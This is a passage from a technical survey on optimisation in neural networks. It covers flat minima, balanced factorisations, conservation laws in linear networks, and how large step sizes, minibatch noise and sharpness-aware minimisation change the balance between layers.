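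| Factorisation | ‖W_1‖_F | ‖W_2‖_F | Sharpness | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 4 | 202 |
| Least trace | 3.16 | 0.316 | 20.2 | 40 |

Each factorisation is the best by one measure and about five times worse than the best by the other.

*Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) avoids this dependence on shape with a *scaled trace*. It divides the second derivatives for W_1 by d_0 and those for W_2 by d_2 before adding them, which gives 2(‖W_1‖_F² + ‖W_2‖_F²). When the loss compares every entry of the product with M, the minima with the least scaled trace are therefore exactly the smallest factorisations, which are the balanced ones.

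Josz disputes one step of their proof, arguing that the singular vectors of balanced factors need not match when singular values repeat, and proves the result another way. The result holds anyway, since the vectors can always be chosen to match. Kamber and Parhi object to extending the conclusion to the largest eigenvalue, for which diag(11, 2, 1) is a counterexample.

Nor does the conclusion carry over to deeper networks. At any depth, the trace is

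2 Σ_j ‖W_L...W_{j+1}‖_F² ‖W_{j−1}...W_1‖_F²,

where the empty products are identity matrices and contribute d_L and d_0. If two matrices multiply to M, the product of their Frobenius norms is at least the nuclear norm ‖M‖_*. The argument for the least sharpness then gives a least trace of

2L (d_0 d_L)^(1/L) ‖M‖_*^(2−2/L).

Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, prove an approximate version for data that consist of suitable linear measurements of M. (Their formula lacks the leading 2, which comes from differentiating a square twice. This does not affect which factors have the least trace.)

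A factorisation reaches this bound only if its first and last layers have singular values proportional to the square roots of those of M, and its middle layers stretch every direction in use by the same amount. For example, with M = diag(8, 1) and three 2 × 2 layers, the balanced factorisation has diag(2, 1) in every layer. The factorisation with the least trace has diag(2.20, 0.78) in the outer layers and 1.65 times the identity in the middle. Its trace is lower than that of the balanced factorisation (178 compared with 186), but its sharpness is higher (99.8 compared with 96).

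The scaled trace has the same problem. Kamber and Parhi give its form for deep networks, with d_0 and d_L replaced by 1. For diag(8, 1), the scaled trace is 118 at the balanced factorisation, but its minimum is 112. Rescaling the trace makes the flattest solutions balanced only when there are two layers.

| Measure to minimise | Two layers | Three or more layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | All balanced factorisations, and usually some unbalanced ones | All balanced factorisations, and usually some unbalanced ones |
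| Trace | Balanced only if M is square | Usually unbalanced, even if M is square |
| Scaled trace | Exactly the balanced factorisations | Usually unbalanced |
| Sum of squared weights | Exactly the balanced factorisations | Exactly the balanced factorisations |

### Measuring the change in the loss directly

Josz proposes a definition of flatness that needs no second derivatives. A point x is at least as flat as a point y if, for every small enough radius r, the largest change in the loss within distance r of x is no greater than the largest change within distance r of y. A point is flat if it is at least as flat as all nearby points with the same loss.

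For a smooth loss, this definition usually agrees with sharpness, because the largest change around a minimum is about ½r² times the sharpness. But it can distinguish between minima of equal sharpness. The minima of x_2² + x_1² x_2⁴ are the points where x_2 = 0, and all have sharpness 2. The largest change around them is about r² + x_1² r⁴, so only the origin is flat. In a simulation by Josz, gradient descent with slowly shrinking steps moved towards the origin.

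One might hope that the finer definition would single out the balanced factorisations, but with two layers and squared error it does not. Josz proves that it selects exactly the factorisations with the least sharpness. At all of them, the largest change within distance r is

(√(2σ_max(M)) r + ½r²)².

This depends only on σ_max(M) and r, so balanced and unbalanced flat minima have the same worst case at every distance.

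The definition helps when the Hessian vanishes. With the loss (w_2 w_1 − 1)⁴, all second derivatives are zero at every minimum, so the minima all have the same sharpness. But the largest change in the loss within a small distance r of a minimum is about (w_1² + w_2²)² r⁴. This is smallest at the balanced minima, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so those are the flat ones.

If one factor appears more than once in the product, the flat minima no longer have factors of equal size. For the loss (w_1² w_2 − 1)², gradient flow conserves w_1² − 2w_2², and Josz's general result for such products shows that a minimum is still flat exactly when this quantity is zero. At these minima, w_1² is twice w_2², with w_1² ≈ 1.26 and w_2² ≈ 0.63.

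ReLU networks can also be flat because a neuron is inactive, which is unrelated to balance. Josz considers a neuron with a constant input of 1, incoming weight x_1, outgoing weight x_2 and an output bias x_3, trained on the target 1. When the neuron is active, the sharpness is 2(x_1² + x_2² + 1). When it is inactive and the bias alone fits the target, the sharpness is 2, whatever the value of x_2. The flattest solutions therefore include ones in which the neuron is inactive and its weights are as unbalanced as we like.

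### Where balanced minima stop being flat

The proof that balanced minima are flat requires a loss that treats errors in all entries of the product alike. In a linear network trained with squared error, the inputs must therefore be uncorrelated and have equal variance. Otherwise, a balanced minimum can be sharper than other minima.

Balanced solutions are not always the flattest. Suppose a network has two inputs with variances 4 and 1, one hidden neuron and one output, and the target depends only on the second input, with slope 1. Let v be the outgoing weight and p the incoming weight from the second input. At a minimum, vp = 1 and the incoming weight from the first input is zero. The nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian are 8v² and 2(v² + p²), and the sharpness is the larger of the two. At the balanced minimum v = p = 1, the sharpness is 8. Lowering v to 0.76 and raising p to 1.32 reduces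 it to about 4.6, because a smaller outgoing weight makes the output less sensitive to changes in the weight from the first input, which has the larger variance.

When the data are general linear measurements of M, the link with the scaled trace weakens in the same way. Ding and colleagues show that the scaled trace then weights the two factors by matrices computed from the measurements, and that its minimisers are balanced only after this reweighting. If all eigenvalues of the two weighting matrices lie within a factor κ of one another, the nuclear norm of D_1 is at most 2(κ² − 1) times that of the true matrix. For κ = 1.1, the bound is 0.42 times the true matrix's nuclear norm.

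The sharpness formulas also assume that the model fits the target exactly. If an error remains, the Hessian has an extra term, in which the error multiplies the second derivatives of the product. This happens when a hidden layer is narrower than the rank of M, or when training uses weight decay.

Whether balanced minima are flat depends on the loss. Josz analyses a network with one input, one hidden neuron and two outputs, trained on the sum of the absolute errors. By Josz's definition, its flat minima are balanced only if the two targets have equal absolute values. For targets 3 and 1, the squared incoming weight is 2.83 at the flat minimum and 3.16 at the balanced one, although the two minima differ in steepness by only about 0.3%.

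Kamber and Parhi exclude losses whose Hessian vanishes at the minimum, and they cite evidence that a quadratic approximation also fails for cross-entropy. When a linear rule separates the classes, cross-entropy has no finite minimum at which to compare the sharpness of different factorisations, and its second derivatives with respect to the outputs shrink as the outputs grow.

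## How do finite step sizes change the balance?

Gradient flow keeps the starting imbalance and ends at whichever minimum that imbalance allows, however sharp it is. The finite steps of gradient descent change the imbalance. Small steps barely change it, but large steps can remove most of it because they prevent gradient descent from settling at a sharp minimum. This happens even when every step uses the full dataset, so it does not depend on minibatch noise.

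### The exact change in one step

Take two scalar factors with the loss F = ½(w_2 w_1 − m)², and let r = w_2 w_1 − m be the error. One step replaces w_1 with w_1 − ηr w_2 and w_2 with w_2 − ηr w_1. It therefore multiplies the sum w_2 + w_1 by 1 − ηr and the difference w_2 − w_1 by 1 + ηr. The imbalance D = w_2² − w_1² is the product of the sum and the difference, so its new value is

(1 − η²r²) D.

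The terms proportional to η cancel, as the conservation law requires, leaving only a term proportional to η². The step shrinks |D| if |ηr| is between 0 and √2, and it keeps the sign of D if |ηr| < 1. D stops changing once the error reaches zero.

*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) uses this identity to solve much of the two-factor model. *Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization* (Gan, 2026) points out that the same identity holds for other losses, with the slope F'(w) in place of r. If |F'(w)| never exceeds some bound B, a step size below 1/B never increases |D|.

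For matrices, the terms proportional to η again cancel between neighbouring layers, and the new imbalance is

D_j + η²(G_{j+1}^T G_{j+1} − G_j G_j^T),

where G_j is the gradient for layer j. The change is η² times the imbalance of the gradients themselves. With two scalars, the gradient of each factor is r times the other factor, so the smaller factor has the larger gradient and catches up. Matrices need not follow this pattern, and a step can even unbalance factors that were balanced. Suppose a hidden neuron has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 1, and the model's only error, of size c, is in the coefficient of the second input. The gradient is (0, c) for the incoming weights and zero for the outgoing one. A step lengthens the incoming vector, and D goes from 0 to −η²c².

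Hofmann gives the general formula for such a neuron, with incoming weights u and D = v² − ‖u‖², where v is the outgoing weight. If the vector z holds the errors in the coefficients, the new imbalance is

(1 − η²‖z‖²) D − η²(‖u‖²‖z‖² − (u·z)²).

The first term shrinks D as before. The second term is zero when the error is parallel to u and otherwise pushes towards larger incoming weights, so it helps reduce a positive imbalance but can make a negative one worse.

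### Small steps

Over a fixed training time, these η² changes add up to a drift roughly proportional to η, so small steps nearly conserve the imbalance. Starting from (0.1, 5) with a target of 4, gradient descent lowers D by 0.28% when η = 0.01 and by 0.025% when η = 0.001.

Du and colleagues used this near-conservation to prove convergence when factorising a rank-k matrix M into two factors, with a step size proportional to 1/(t+1), where t counts the steps. The squared step sizes have a finite sum, which keeps the total drift small, while the step sizes have an infinite sum, so training can still move the weights as far as needed. Step sizes that decay faster than 1/√t, but no faster than 1/t, also work. If the starting weights are Gaussian and small enough, then with high probability ‖D_1‖_F never exceeds a chosen tolerance, the loss never rises, and each factor's squared norm stays below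 5√k‖M‖_F. The factors converge, and their product ends within the same tolerance of M.

For a rank-one target, they also proved convergence with a small constant step size. Their proof shows only that the two factors' components along the target stay within a constant multiple of each other, but this is enough for the error to fall exponentially. In 2021, Ye and Du extended the convergence result for general matrices to small constant steps, again starting from small random weights.

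Gan's theorem covers two-layer factorisations with a convex loss whose gradient is bounded and changes at a bounded rate, such as cross-entropy when it has a finite minimum. If the step size is below a threshold that depends only on the loss, the weights stay bounded and the loss converges from any initial weights, however large. The proof is difficult because the nuclear norm of D_1 can rise. In each hidden direction, updates to the larger factor can add to the imbalance. Gan therefore adds correction terms to the nuclear norm so that the total falls at every step. The theorem does not cover squared error, whose gradient is unbounded, and it does not show that the factors become balanced.

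### Why a large step cannot stay at a sharp minimum

Close to a minimum of the scalar model, one step multiplies the error r by about 1 − ηs, where s = w_1² + w_2² is the sharpness. (The factor ½ in this loss halves the earlier value.) If s exceeds 2/η, this multiplier is below −1, so the error changes sign and grows at every step. Since s = √(D² + 4m²), a minimum can be stable only if

|D| ≤ 2√(1/η² − m²).

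The growing error also shrinks D, because each step multiplies D by 1 − η²r². As D shrinks, the factors move toward flatter minima until they reach a stable one. The table shows the outcome for the start (0.1, 5) and a target of 4.

| Step size η | Final D | Final sharpness | Stability limit 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 24.99 | 26.2 | None |
| 0.01 | 24.92 | 26.2 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 24.17 | 25.5 | 40 |
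| 0.08 | 17.89 | 19.6 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 6.28 | 10.2 | 20 |

The minimum that gradient flow reaches is stable for the first two step sizes and unstable for the last two. With η = 0.1, the product goes from 0.5 to 9.3, then to −3.3, 7.4, 2.6, 3.8 and 4.0. The loss rises for two steps before it falls, a pattern researchers call a *catapult*, and three quarters of the imbalance disappears within six steps.

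### Convergence beyond the usual limit

A step this large could also make the error grow for ever. Wang and colleagues proved that it does not, up to about twice the classical limit, in a linear network with one input, one output and any number of hidden neurons. Let u and v hold the incoming and outgoing weights, with starting values u_0 and v_0 and a target m > 0 for u·v. From almost every start, gradient descent converges to a global minimum if

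η ≤ 4/(‖u_0‖² + ‖v_0‖² + 4m) and η ≤ 1/(3m).

Near a very unbalanced minimum, the sharpness is about ‖u_0‖² + ‖v_0‖², so the first condition allows steps of almost 4 divided by the initial sharpness. Classical theory stops at 2 divided by the sharpness. The minimum that training reaches satisfies

‖u‖² + ‖v‖² ≤ 2/η.

Any stable minimum has to meet this condition, and by the theorem, training reaches one. Since u·v = m there, ‖u − v‖² is at most 2/η − 2m, so a larger step size puts a tighter limit on how far apart the factors can be. The proof splits training into two phases. In the first, ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² falls, either at every step or at every second step, as the weights leave the sharp region. In the second, the weights converge to a minimum in the flatter region.

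In one run with ten hidden neurons and a target of 1, Wang and colleagues used the largest step size that the theorem allows, about 0.0122. The two vectors started with norms of 18 and 0.09, and the distance between them fell from 17.9986 to 0.0154. The theorem guarantees only a distance below 12.7, more than 800 times the distance reached. The final sharpness was about 2.0002, although any value up to 164 would have been stable. Stability therefore explains why the vectors had to move closer together, but not why they became almost equal.

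Wang and colleagues also prove convergence for the best rank-one approximation of a multiple of the identity. For general matrices, they bound the gap between the factors' norms at the end of training and observe balancing in experiments, but do not prove convergence.

### Where the imbalance stops shrinking

*Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* averages out these oscillations using the *central flow*, a smooth approximation to the averaged path with an extra term for the size of the oscillations. For two scalars, |D| falls under this flow while the oscillations last and then stays constant, usually above zero. In three runs with a target of 1 and step sizes between 0.90 and 0.96, the final imbalance lay on the stability bound, 2√(1/η² − 1).

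Hofmann follows the individual steps and finds that the imbalance ends below this bound. Suppose the factors start close to a minimum that is slightly too sharp, and let ε_0 = ηs − 2 be the initial excess over the stability limit. The error grows in a burst that shrinks D and then dies out. For a target of 1 and η just below 1, Hofmann's equation for the end point has the solution

ε_end = −ε_0/(1 + 4ε_0/μ), with μ = 2(1 − η²)/η².

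The negative sign means that the burst overshoots into the stable region. With η = 0.95, stability requires |D| to be at most 0.66, and a run that starts at D = 0.94 ends at about 0.53. The central flow probably does not reproduce this overshoot because it holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η while the oscillations last.

According to the same formula, ε_end cannot fall below −μ/4. When η is above about 0.64, the burst therefore ends before the factors balance, however sharp the starting point. With smaller step sizes, a large enough excess can bring the factors to balance. The near-perfect balance in Wang and colleagues' run fits this, although their step size of 0.0122 is far outside the range where the formula is accurate.

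### The effect of the loss function

Squared error is a favourable case. *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares losses F(w) that all have their minimum at w = 1 and the same sharpness there, w_1² + w_2², but grow at different rates away from it.

For losses that grow no faster than |w|, the paper proves that large steps bring the final sharpness to just below 2/η, with a gap roughly proportional to η. The factors then end almost as unbalanced as stability permits. Even so, a step size η of 4 divided by the initial sharpness reduces the sharpness to about half its initial value. These runs also reproduce the *edge of stability*, a regime common in neural networks in which the sharpness rises to about 2/η and hovers there. According to the paper, balancing happens while the sharpness first drops, and the later rise towards 2/η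 is a different process.

Fast-growing losses, such as (1 − w^b)²/(2b²) with b = 3, 5 and so on, are so steep far from the minimum that only tiny steps avoid divergence. Near the minimum, these steps are far below the stability limit, so they don't force the factors to rebalance. The paper proves that for many starting points (w_2 − w_1)² need not shrink at all, even with the largest steps the theorem allows.

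The squared gap (w_2 − w_1)² exaggerates the failure to balance, because it depends on the product as well as on D. With b = 3, factors of 1 and 6 and η = 0.000056, the first step takes the product from 6 to 0.78, and later steps bring it to 1. The squared gap rises from 25 to 32, while D falls from 35 to 34.3. Balancing is lost here in the sense that D stays nearly constant, as it does with small steps.

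Wang, Xu and colleagues then trained small networks, mostly with two layers, on CIFAR-10 images. Large steps brought the layers' norms closer together with tanh and ReLU activations, but not with the cube of ReLU, which makes the loss grow much faster. These results agree with the theory, although its theorems cover only two scalar factors.

### Steps too large for any minimum

If η exceeds 1/m, even the balanced minimum is too sharp to be stable. The factors can then become equal while continuing to oscillate forever. *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (Chen and Bruna, 2023) proves this for ηm between 1 and 1.5, assuming that both factors stay positive. It also proves that the factors settle into a cycle of two points for ηm up to about 1.121. With m = 1 and η = 1.1, for example, both factors alternate between 0.81 and 1.12, and their product alternates between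 0.66 and 1.25.

Hofmann's exact solution agrees with this and extends it. For m = 1, two steps near the cycle multiply a small imbalance by 3 − 2η, which is 0.8 at η = 1.1. The cycle continues to attract nearby points up to η = √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236. Beyond that, longer cycles and then chaos replace it, but in Hofmann's simulations, oscillations with equal factors still attracted nearby oscillations with unequal factors for every η below 2.

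The oscillation never reaches the target, so it is useful only if the step size later falls. Chen and Bruna note that once the factors are equal, reducing the step size leads them to the flattest minimum. They prove a similar result for a single ReLU neuron that learns a target neuron from inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The neuron aligns with the target's direction, and its incoming and outgoing weights then oscillate with equal size.

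### Matrices and parallel pathways

In matrix factorisation, large steps balance the two factors along the directions that oscillate, but can leave the other directions unbalanced. Chen and Bruna factorised symmetric targets with positive eigenvalues, using a step size η slightly above 1/μ_1, where μ_1 is the largest eigenvalue. The leading direction entered the two-point cycle, and both factors had the same top singular value. When they started near an unbalanced minimum, the other directions kept their unequal split between the factors. This fits the flatness condition for two layers, which constrains only the largest singular value. Chen and Bruna present these matrix results as observations and explain them heuristically.

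Chen and Bruna also found that training stayed bounded only if η(μ_1 + μ_2) was below about 2, where μ_2 is the second eigenvalue. Hofmann derives the same inequality exactly, as the condition for the layers' singular vectors to stay aligned with the target's while the leading direction cycles. Above this threshold, Chen and Bruna's runs diverged, whereas Hofmann's simulations settled into a persistent misaligned oscillation.

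The central flow analysis tracks the whole imbalance matrix. In its runs with two hidden neurons and a 3 × 3 target, the Hessian had only one unstable direction at any time. But that direction changed during training, and by the end none of the three conservation laws, nor any fixed combination of them, still held. Even exactly balanced factors can become unbalanced under this flow if the oscillations are larger in one factor than in the other.

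In deep networks, there can also be balance between parallel chains of layers, called pathways, whose outputs are added together. Kim and Lee (2026) study such networks in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*. They start each pathway with balanced layers, which stay balanced for symmetric targets, and examine how the pathways divide the target between them. With more than two layers, gradient flow amplifies small initial differences, and one pathway ends up carrying nearly all of each singular value.

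Sharing the work gives a flatter minimum. If pathway h carries σ_h of a singular value, the curvature for that singular value is

L Σ_h σ_h^(2−2/L),

which is smallest when H pathways carry equal shares. Sharing equally multiplies the sharpness of the single-pathway solution by H^(2/L−1). For two pathways of 20 layers and a singular value of 1, the sharpness falls from 20 to 10.7. Step sizes between 0.1 and 0.187 therefore make the single-pathway solution unstable but leave the shared one stable. In Kim and Lee's runs with such steps, one pathway dominated at first, and oscillations then moved part of the signal to the other until the sharpness fell to 2/η. They saw the same pattern in a three-layer network with two pathways and tanh activations.

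The same mechanism acts between pathways as between layers, except that gradient flow creates the imbalance between pathways, while imbalance between layers has to be present at the start. With two layers, the exponent 2/L − 1 is zero, so splitting the signal between pathways does not change the sharpness.

### Drift in ReLU networks

ReLU networks without biases have a similar one-step law for whole layers. Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, shows that one step changes ‖W_{j+1}‖_F² − ‖W_j‖_F² by exactly

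η²(‖G_{j+1}‖_F² − ‖G_j‖_F²).

In small networks, Medeiros measured a total drift that grew as η to a power between about 1.1 and 1.6. Over a fixed number of steps, the drift from directions in which training has already converged is roughly proportional to η, while the drift from directions still far from convergence is proportional to η², so a mixture gives a power in between. The power rose with network width under squared error but stayed near 1 under cross-entropy. At the edge of stability, neurons switch on and off often enough that this explanation no longer holds, and a single power law fits less well.

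These measurements give the size of the drift but not its direction, so they do not show that the layers became more balanced. The central flow analysis does predict a direction for each neuron. In a network with three hidden neurons and 24 training examples, the difference between a neuron's squared outgoing and incoming lengths rose for some neurons and fell for others. The formula matched the drift as long as no neuron switched on or off during an oscillation, but during the training runs this condition failed in fewer than ten steps.

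## What do minibatch noise and sharpness-aware training do to the balance?

In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the gradient from a minibatch of B training examples equals the full gradient plus a random error with variance proportional to 1/B. For small steps, researchers often approximate SGD by a stochastic differential equation, which adds continuous random noise to gradient flow. The noise strength is T = η/B, where η is the step size, so larger steps and smaller batches both make training noisier.

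In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025) used this approximation to show that minibatch noise breaks the conservation law in a systematic way. With two scalar factors, the noise shrinks the imbalance.

### The law for two scalars

Let g be the slope of the loss on a single example with respect to the product w = w_2 w_1. Over the training examples, g has mean F'(w) and variance V. The noise reaches both factors through the product, so the same random increment dZ appears in both equations:

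dw_1 = −w_2 (F'(w) dt + √(TV) dZ),

dw_2 = −w_1 (F'(w) dt + √(TV) dZ).

When w_1 changes by dw_1, its square changes by 2w_1 dw_1 + (dw_1)². The terms 2w_1 dw_1 and 2w_2 dw_2 are equal, noise included, so they cancel in the difference D = w_2² − w_1². In ordinary calculus the squared increments are negligible, but (dZ)² averages dt, so here they contribute TV w_2² dt to w_1² and TV w_1² dt to w_2². The difference therefore obeys

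dD/dt = −TV D.

The smaller factor receives the larger random pushes, which make its square grow faster on average.

Suppose the loss on each example is ½(wx − y)² and the labels are y = mx + ε, where x has variance 1 and ε is independent label noise of variance σ². At w = m the slope is −εx, so V = σ², and D falls by a factor of e in about B/(η²σ²) steps. With η = 0.1, batches of 100 and σ = 1, this takes about 10,000 steps, the same as with a weight decay of λ = 0.0005. When minibatch noise and weight decay are both present, their rates add up to TV + 2λ.

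The random term cancels because the loss on each example has the rescaling symmetry. Each example's gradient is therefore orthogonal to (w_1, −w_2), the direction that rescales the factors, and so is the difference between a minibatch gradient and the full gradient. Independent Gaussian noise added to each factor is generally not orthogonal to this direction. If both factors receive noise of variance s² per unit of time, the average of D stays constant, but the variance of D grows at the rate 4s² times the average of w_1² + w_2². In a two-factor regression by Ziyin and colleagues, the imbalance stayed constant under gradient descent, decayed to zero under SGD, and spread more and more widely under gradient descent with added Gaussian noise.

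In a product of more than two scalars, the difference between the squares of any two factors decays at a rate of TV times the squared product of the other factors, so balancing is slow when those other factors are small.

Strong noise can also drive both factors to zero. For the loss (wx − y)² and two balanced factors near zero, the logarithm of each factor drifts at an average rate of 2E[xy] − 2T Var[xy], where E is the mean over the data. When T exceeds E[xy]/Var[xy], the drift is negative, and Ziyin and colleagues show that the factors then converge to zero with probability one. Noise can therefore erase a real signal if it is weak. For y = 0.01x + ε with unit variances, the threshold is about 0.01, which SGD reaches with η = 0.1 and batches of ten.

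### SGD balances gradient noise

When the factors are vectors, SGD does not generally make their norms equal. Let u and v be a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. For any loss with the rescaling symmetry, Ziyin and colleagues prove that

d(‖v‖² − ‖u‖²)/dt = T (N_v − N_u),

where N_v is the sum of the variances of the per-example gradient over the entries of v, and N_u is the same sum for u. The difference stops changing when the two sides have equal gradient noise. Multiplying u by c and dividing v by c multiplies N_u by 1/c² and N_v by c². If both start above zero, exactly one positive c makes them equal.

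The norms of the two layers can end up far apart, as in a linear neuron with d uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, an incoming weight vector u and a single outgoing weight v. At the solution, the remaining error is label noise of variance σ². The gradient for v then has variance σ²‖u‖², while the gradient for u has total variance σ²v²d, because v scales the noise in each of d weights. The two variances are equal when ‖u‖² = d v². With 100 inputs, the norm of u is then ten times the magnitude of v. This factorisation of the solution has the smallest Hessian trace.

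Ziyin and colleagues tested the law on a ReLU network with 20 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 20 outputs. They trained it to reproduce its Gaussian inputs, using labels with added unit-variance noise. The norms of the two layers became approximately but not exactly equal, while the two noise terms converged to the same value. This setting favours equal norms because the network has as many inputs as outputs and all directions have the same variance.

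For linear layers, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive a condition on the whole matrices. Let Σ_x be the covariance of the inputs and Σ_ε that of the label noise. When a two-layer network has learned the true linear map, the systematic drift of the imbalance stops if

W_1 Σ_x W_1^T / trace(Σ_x) = W_2^T Σ_ε W_2 / trace(Σ_ε).

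This follows from averaging the exact change in D_1 over one minibatch step, η²(G_2^T G_2 − G_1 G_1^T), over the data. If Σ_x and Σ_ε are both multiples of the identity, the condition reduces to d_2 W_1 W_1^T = d_0 W_2^T W_2, where d_0 and d_2 are the numbers of inputs and outputs. The layers are then balanced only if d_0 = d_2 or the product is zero.

Minibatch noise acts like weight decay on the imbalance between two scalar layers, but when the layers are matrices, noise and weight decay can select different solutions. In one test, 50 of 100 inputs had variance φ and the other 50 had variance 2 − φ. Gradient descent with weight decay equalised the layers' norms for every φ, whereas SGD equalised them only at φ = 1. At φ = 0.5, the formula predicts that the first layer's squared norm is about 15% larger than the second's. SGD ended at sharper or flatter minima than weight decay did, depending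 on the data.

The condition also describes some nonlinear networks. Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer tanh network on 40 inputs, with label noise five times as large in one output as in the others. After 10,000 steps of SGD, the two sides of the equation looked alike, while full-batch gradient descent left them very different. Networks with ReLU, leaky ReLU and swish activations behaved the same way under SGD.

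### When every example is fitted exactly

The balancing force comes from differences in the slope g between examples. If the model fits every example exactly, every g is zero, so V = 0 and the imbalance stops changing, whatever its value. The remaining imbalance depends on how quickly the errors disappear.

The start (0.1, 5) with a target of 4 shows how weak the effect can be. With η = 0.01, Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels y = 4x and batches of ten, D falls by about 0.35% on average, compared with 0.28% for gradient descent on the full loss. If the labels had noise of variance 1, D would keep shrinking after the product reached its target, by a factor of e in somewhat under 100,000 steps.

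Ziyin and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that exact fits are irrelevant to large language models, which train on far more text than they could memorise. The 2025 paper proves that in two-layer ReLU networks, full-rank input and label-noise covariances keep the gradient noise above zero on both sides of every neuron that is ever active.

### Other continuous symmetries

The same argument applies to any symmetry that moves the weights θ in the direction Aθ, for a fixed symmetric matrix A. Gradient flow conserves θ^T A θ, and minibatch noise changes it at the rate T trace(AC), where C is the covariance of the per-example gradients. Noise along eigenvectors of A with positive eigenvalues increases this quantity, and noise along those with negative eigenvalues decreases it. For two scalars, A = diag(−1, 1), which recovers the first law.

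Ziyin and colleagues prove that the drift is zero at exactly one point along such a symmetry, unless it is zero everywhere. They call this point a *noise equilibrium*. The drift points towards it from both sides, so if the noise persists for long enough, the starting imbalance no longer determines where training ends.

The equilibrium can lie at infinity. With normalisation, gradient flow conserves the squared norm of the weights, so A is the identity and minibatch noise can only increase that norm. In two normalised tanh networks, the norm rose steadily under SGD and stayed constant under gradient descent. Weight decay stops this growth.

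At a noise equilibrium of a deep linear network, the structure of the task is concentrated in the first and last layers, and each middle layer is a scalar multiple of a matrix with orthonormal columns. For uncorrelated inputs and label noise with equal variances, this factorisation minimises the Hessian trace. In a multilayer linear network trained on MNIST digits, the middle layers converged to a common norm whether their starting norms were equal or random, while the outer layers settled at different norms.

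### Choosing among factorisations of the identity

*Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) isolates this selection by training two square layers on labels y = x + ε, so every pair with W_2 = W_1^{-1} is equally good. Each layer is the identity plus a trainable matrix, as in a residual network, so setting both trainable matrices to zero solves the task.

Their predictions come from an effective loss, which accounts for finite steps to leading order by adding η/4 times the mean squared length of the minibatch gradient to the ordinary loss. For scalar factors with unit variances, the added term is proportional to w_1² + w_2² at the solutions and is smallest among them at w_1 = w_2 = 1 and w_1 = w_2 = −1. In the experiments, SGD quickly reached the hyperbola w_2 w_1 = 1, then drifted slowly along it to one of these two points.

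When the layers are matrices, the balance depends on the noise in each output. If output direction i has noise variance ν_i and the first layer stretches it by a_i, the extra term is proportional to the sum of a_i² + ν_i/a_i², which is smallest when a_i = ν_i^{1/4}. Equal variances therefore lead to orthogonal layers, which are balanced. With variances 1.9 and 0.1, the first layer has singular values 1.17 and 0.56, and the imbalance is diag(−0.65, 2.85).

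In 16 dimensions, the SGD results closely matched both predictions. With equal variances, the layers were nearly orthogonal in all 16 runs after two million steps. With unequal variances, the singular values followed the fourth-root law. Weight decay on the trainable matrices pulled these values towards 1, but in theory no finite decay strength brings them exactly to 1.

Arditi and colleagues then wrote each trainable matrix as a product of two factors. The network could represent the same functions as before, but SGD now drove the trainable matrices towards zero without any weight decay. The gradient noise vanishes when both factors are zero.

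These results do not prove that SGD converges to the predicted solutions. Arditi and colleagues also found discrepancies when the input covariance and the label-noise covariance did not commute.

### How well does the equation describe real SGD?

For two scalars, we can check the law without the stochastic differential equation. The exact one-step identity for gradient descent also holds for a minibatch. If g_B is the average slope over the batch, one step multiplies D by 1 − η²g_B². The mean of g_B² is F'(w)² + V/B, so over one unit of time, or 1/η steps, D shrinks at an average rate of about

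ηF'(w)² + TV.

The first term is the effect of finite steps on the full loss, which the simplest form of the equation omits. The second is the noise law. The first term shrinks as training settles, while label noise keeps the second from vanishing.

The 2024 paper similarly concludes that, for discrete steps in general, finite step size is the essential cause of balancing. It adds that in practice SGD finds the equilibria much more easily than gradient descent does. In its experiments on linear networks, measurements came closer to the theory as the step size fell.

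The approximation is less reliable for large steps and rare, extreme examples. If |ηg_B| exceeds √2, a step enlarges the imbalance, which cannot happen in the equation for two scalars. Balancing also takes a time proportional to 1/T, so a small error per step has more time to build up than while the loss is falling. Ziyin and colleagues justify the equation by assuming a small step size, and do not bound the error over such long times.

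### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that seeks flat minima. At each step it computes the minibatch gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ uphill along it, and computes a second gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and uses the second gradient to take a descent step. To first order, this adds ρ times the length of the minibatch gradient to the loss, much as the effective loss for SGD adds a multiple of the squared length.

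For two scalars, let g be the minibatch slope with respect to the product. The uphill move replaces w_1 with w_1 + a w_2 and w_2 with w_2 + a w_1, where a = ρ sign(g)/√(w_1² + w_2²). If g̃ is the slope at the new point, then in the limit of small steps

dw_1/dt = −g̃(w_2 + a w_1) and dw_2/dt = −g̃(w_1 + a w_2).

Multiplying by 2w_1 and 2w_2 and subtracting gives dD/dt = −2a g̃ D. When ρ is small, g̃ is close to g, and

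dD/dt ≈ −2ρ|g| D/√(w_1² + w_2²).

Unlike the rate from minibatch noise, this rate does not go to zero as the step size does. It depends on the average of |g| over minibatches, so noisy examples with opposing slopes still contribute when their average slope is zero.

Li, Zhang and He (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems*, derived this behaviour for two vectors whose inner product the model uses. When the model uses their outer product, a rank-one matrix, the leading term is

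dD/dt ≈ 2ρ(‖G_2‖² − ‖G_1‖²)/√(‖G_1‖² + ‖G_2‖²),

where D is the difference between the factors' squared norms and G_1 and G_2 are their gradients. SAM thus equalises the sizes of the gradients, and the imbalance shrinks only until it reaches a threshold that depends on the data. In simulations with η = 0.0001, D fell faster when the data were noisier, and stayed constant under SGD. Li and colleagues state that SGD conserves the imbalance, but their theorem concerns the limit η → 0, in which T also vanishes, so it does not contradict the noise law.

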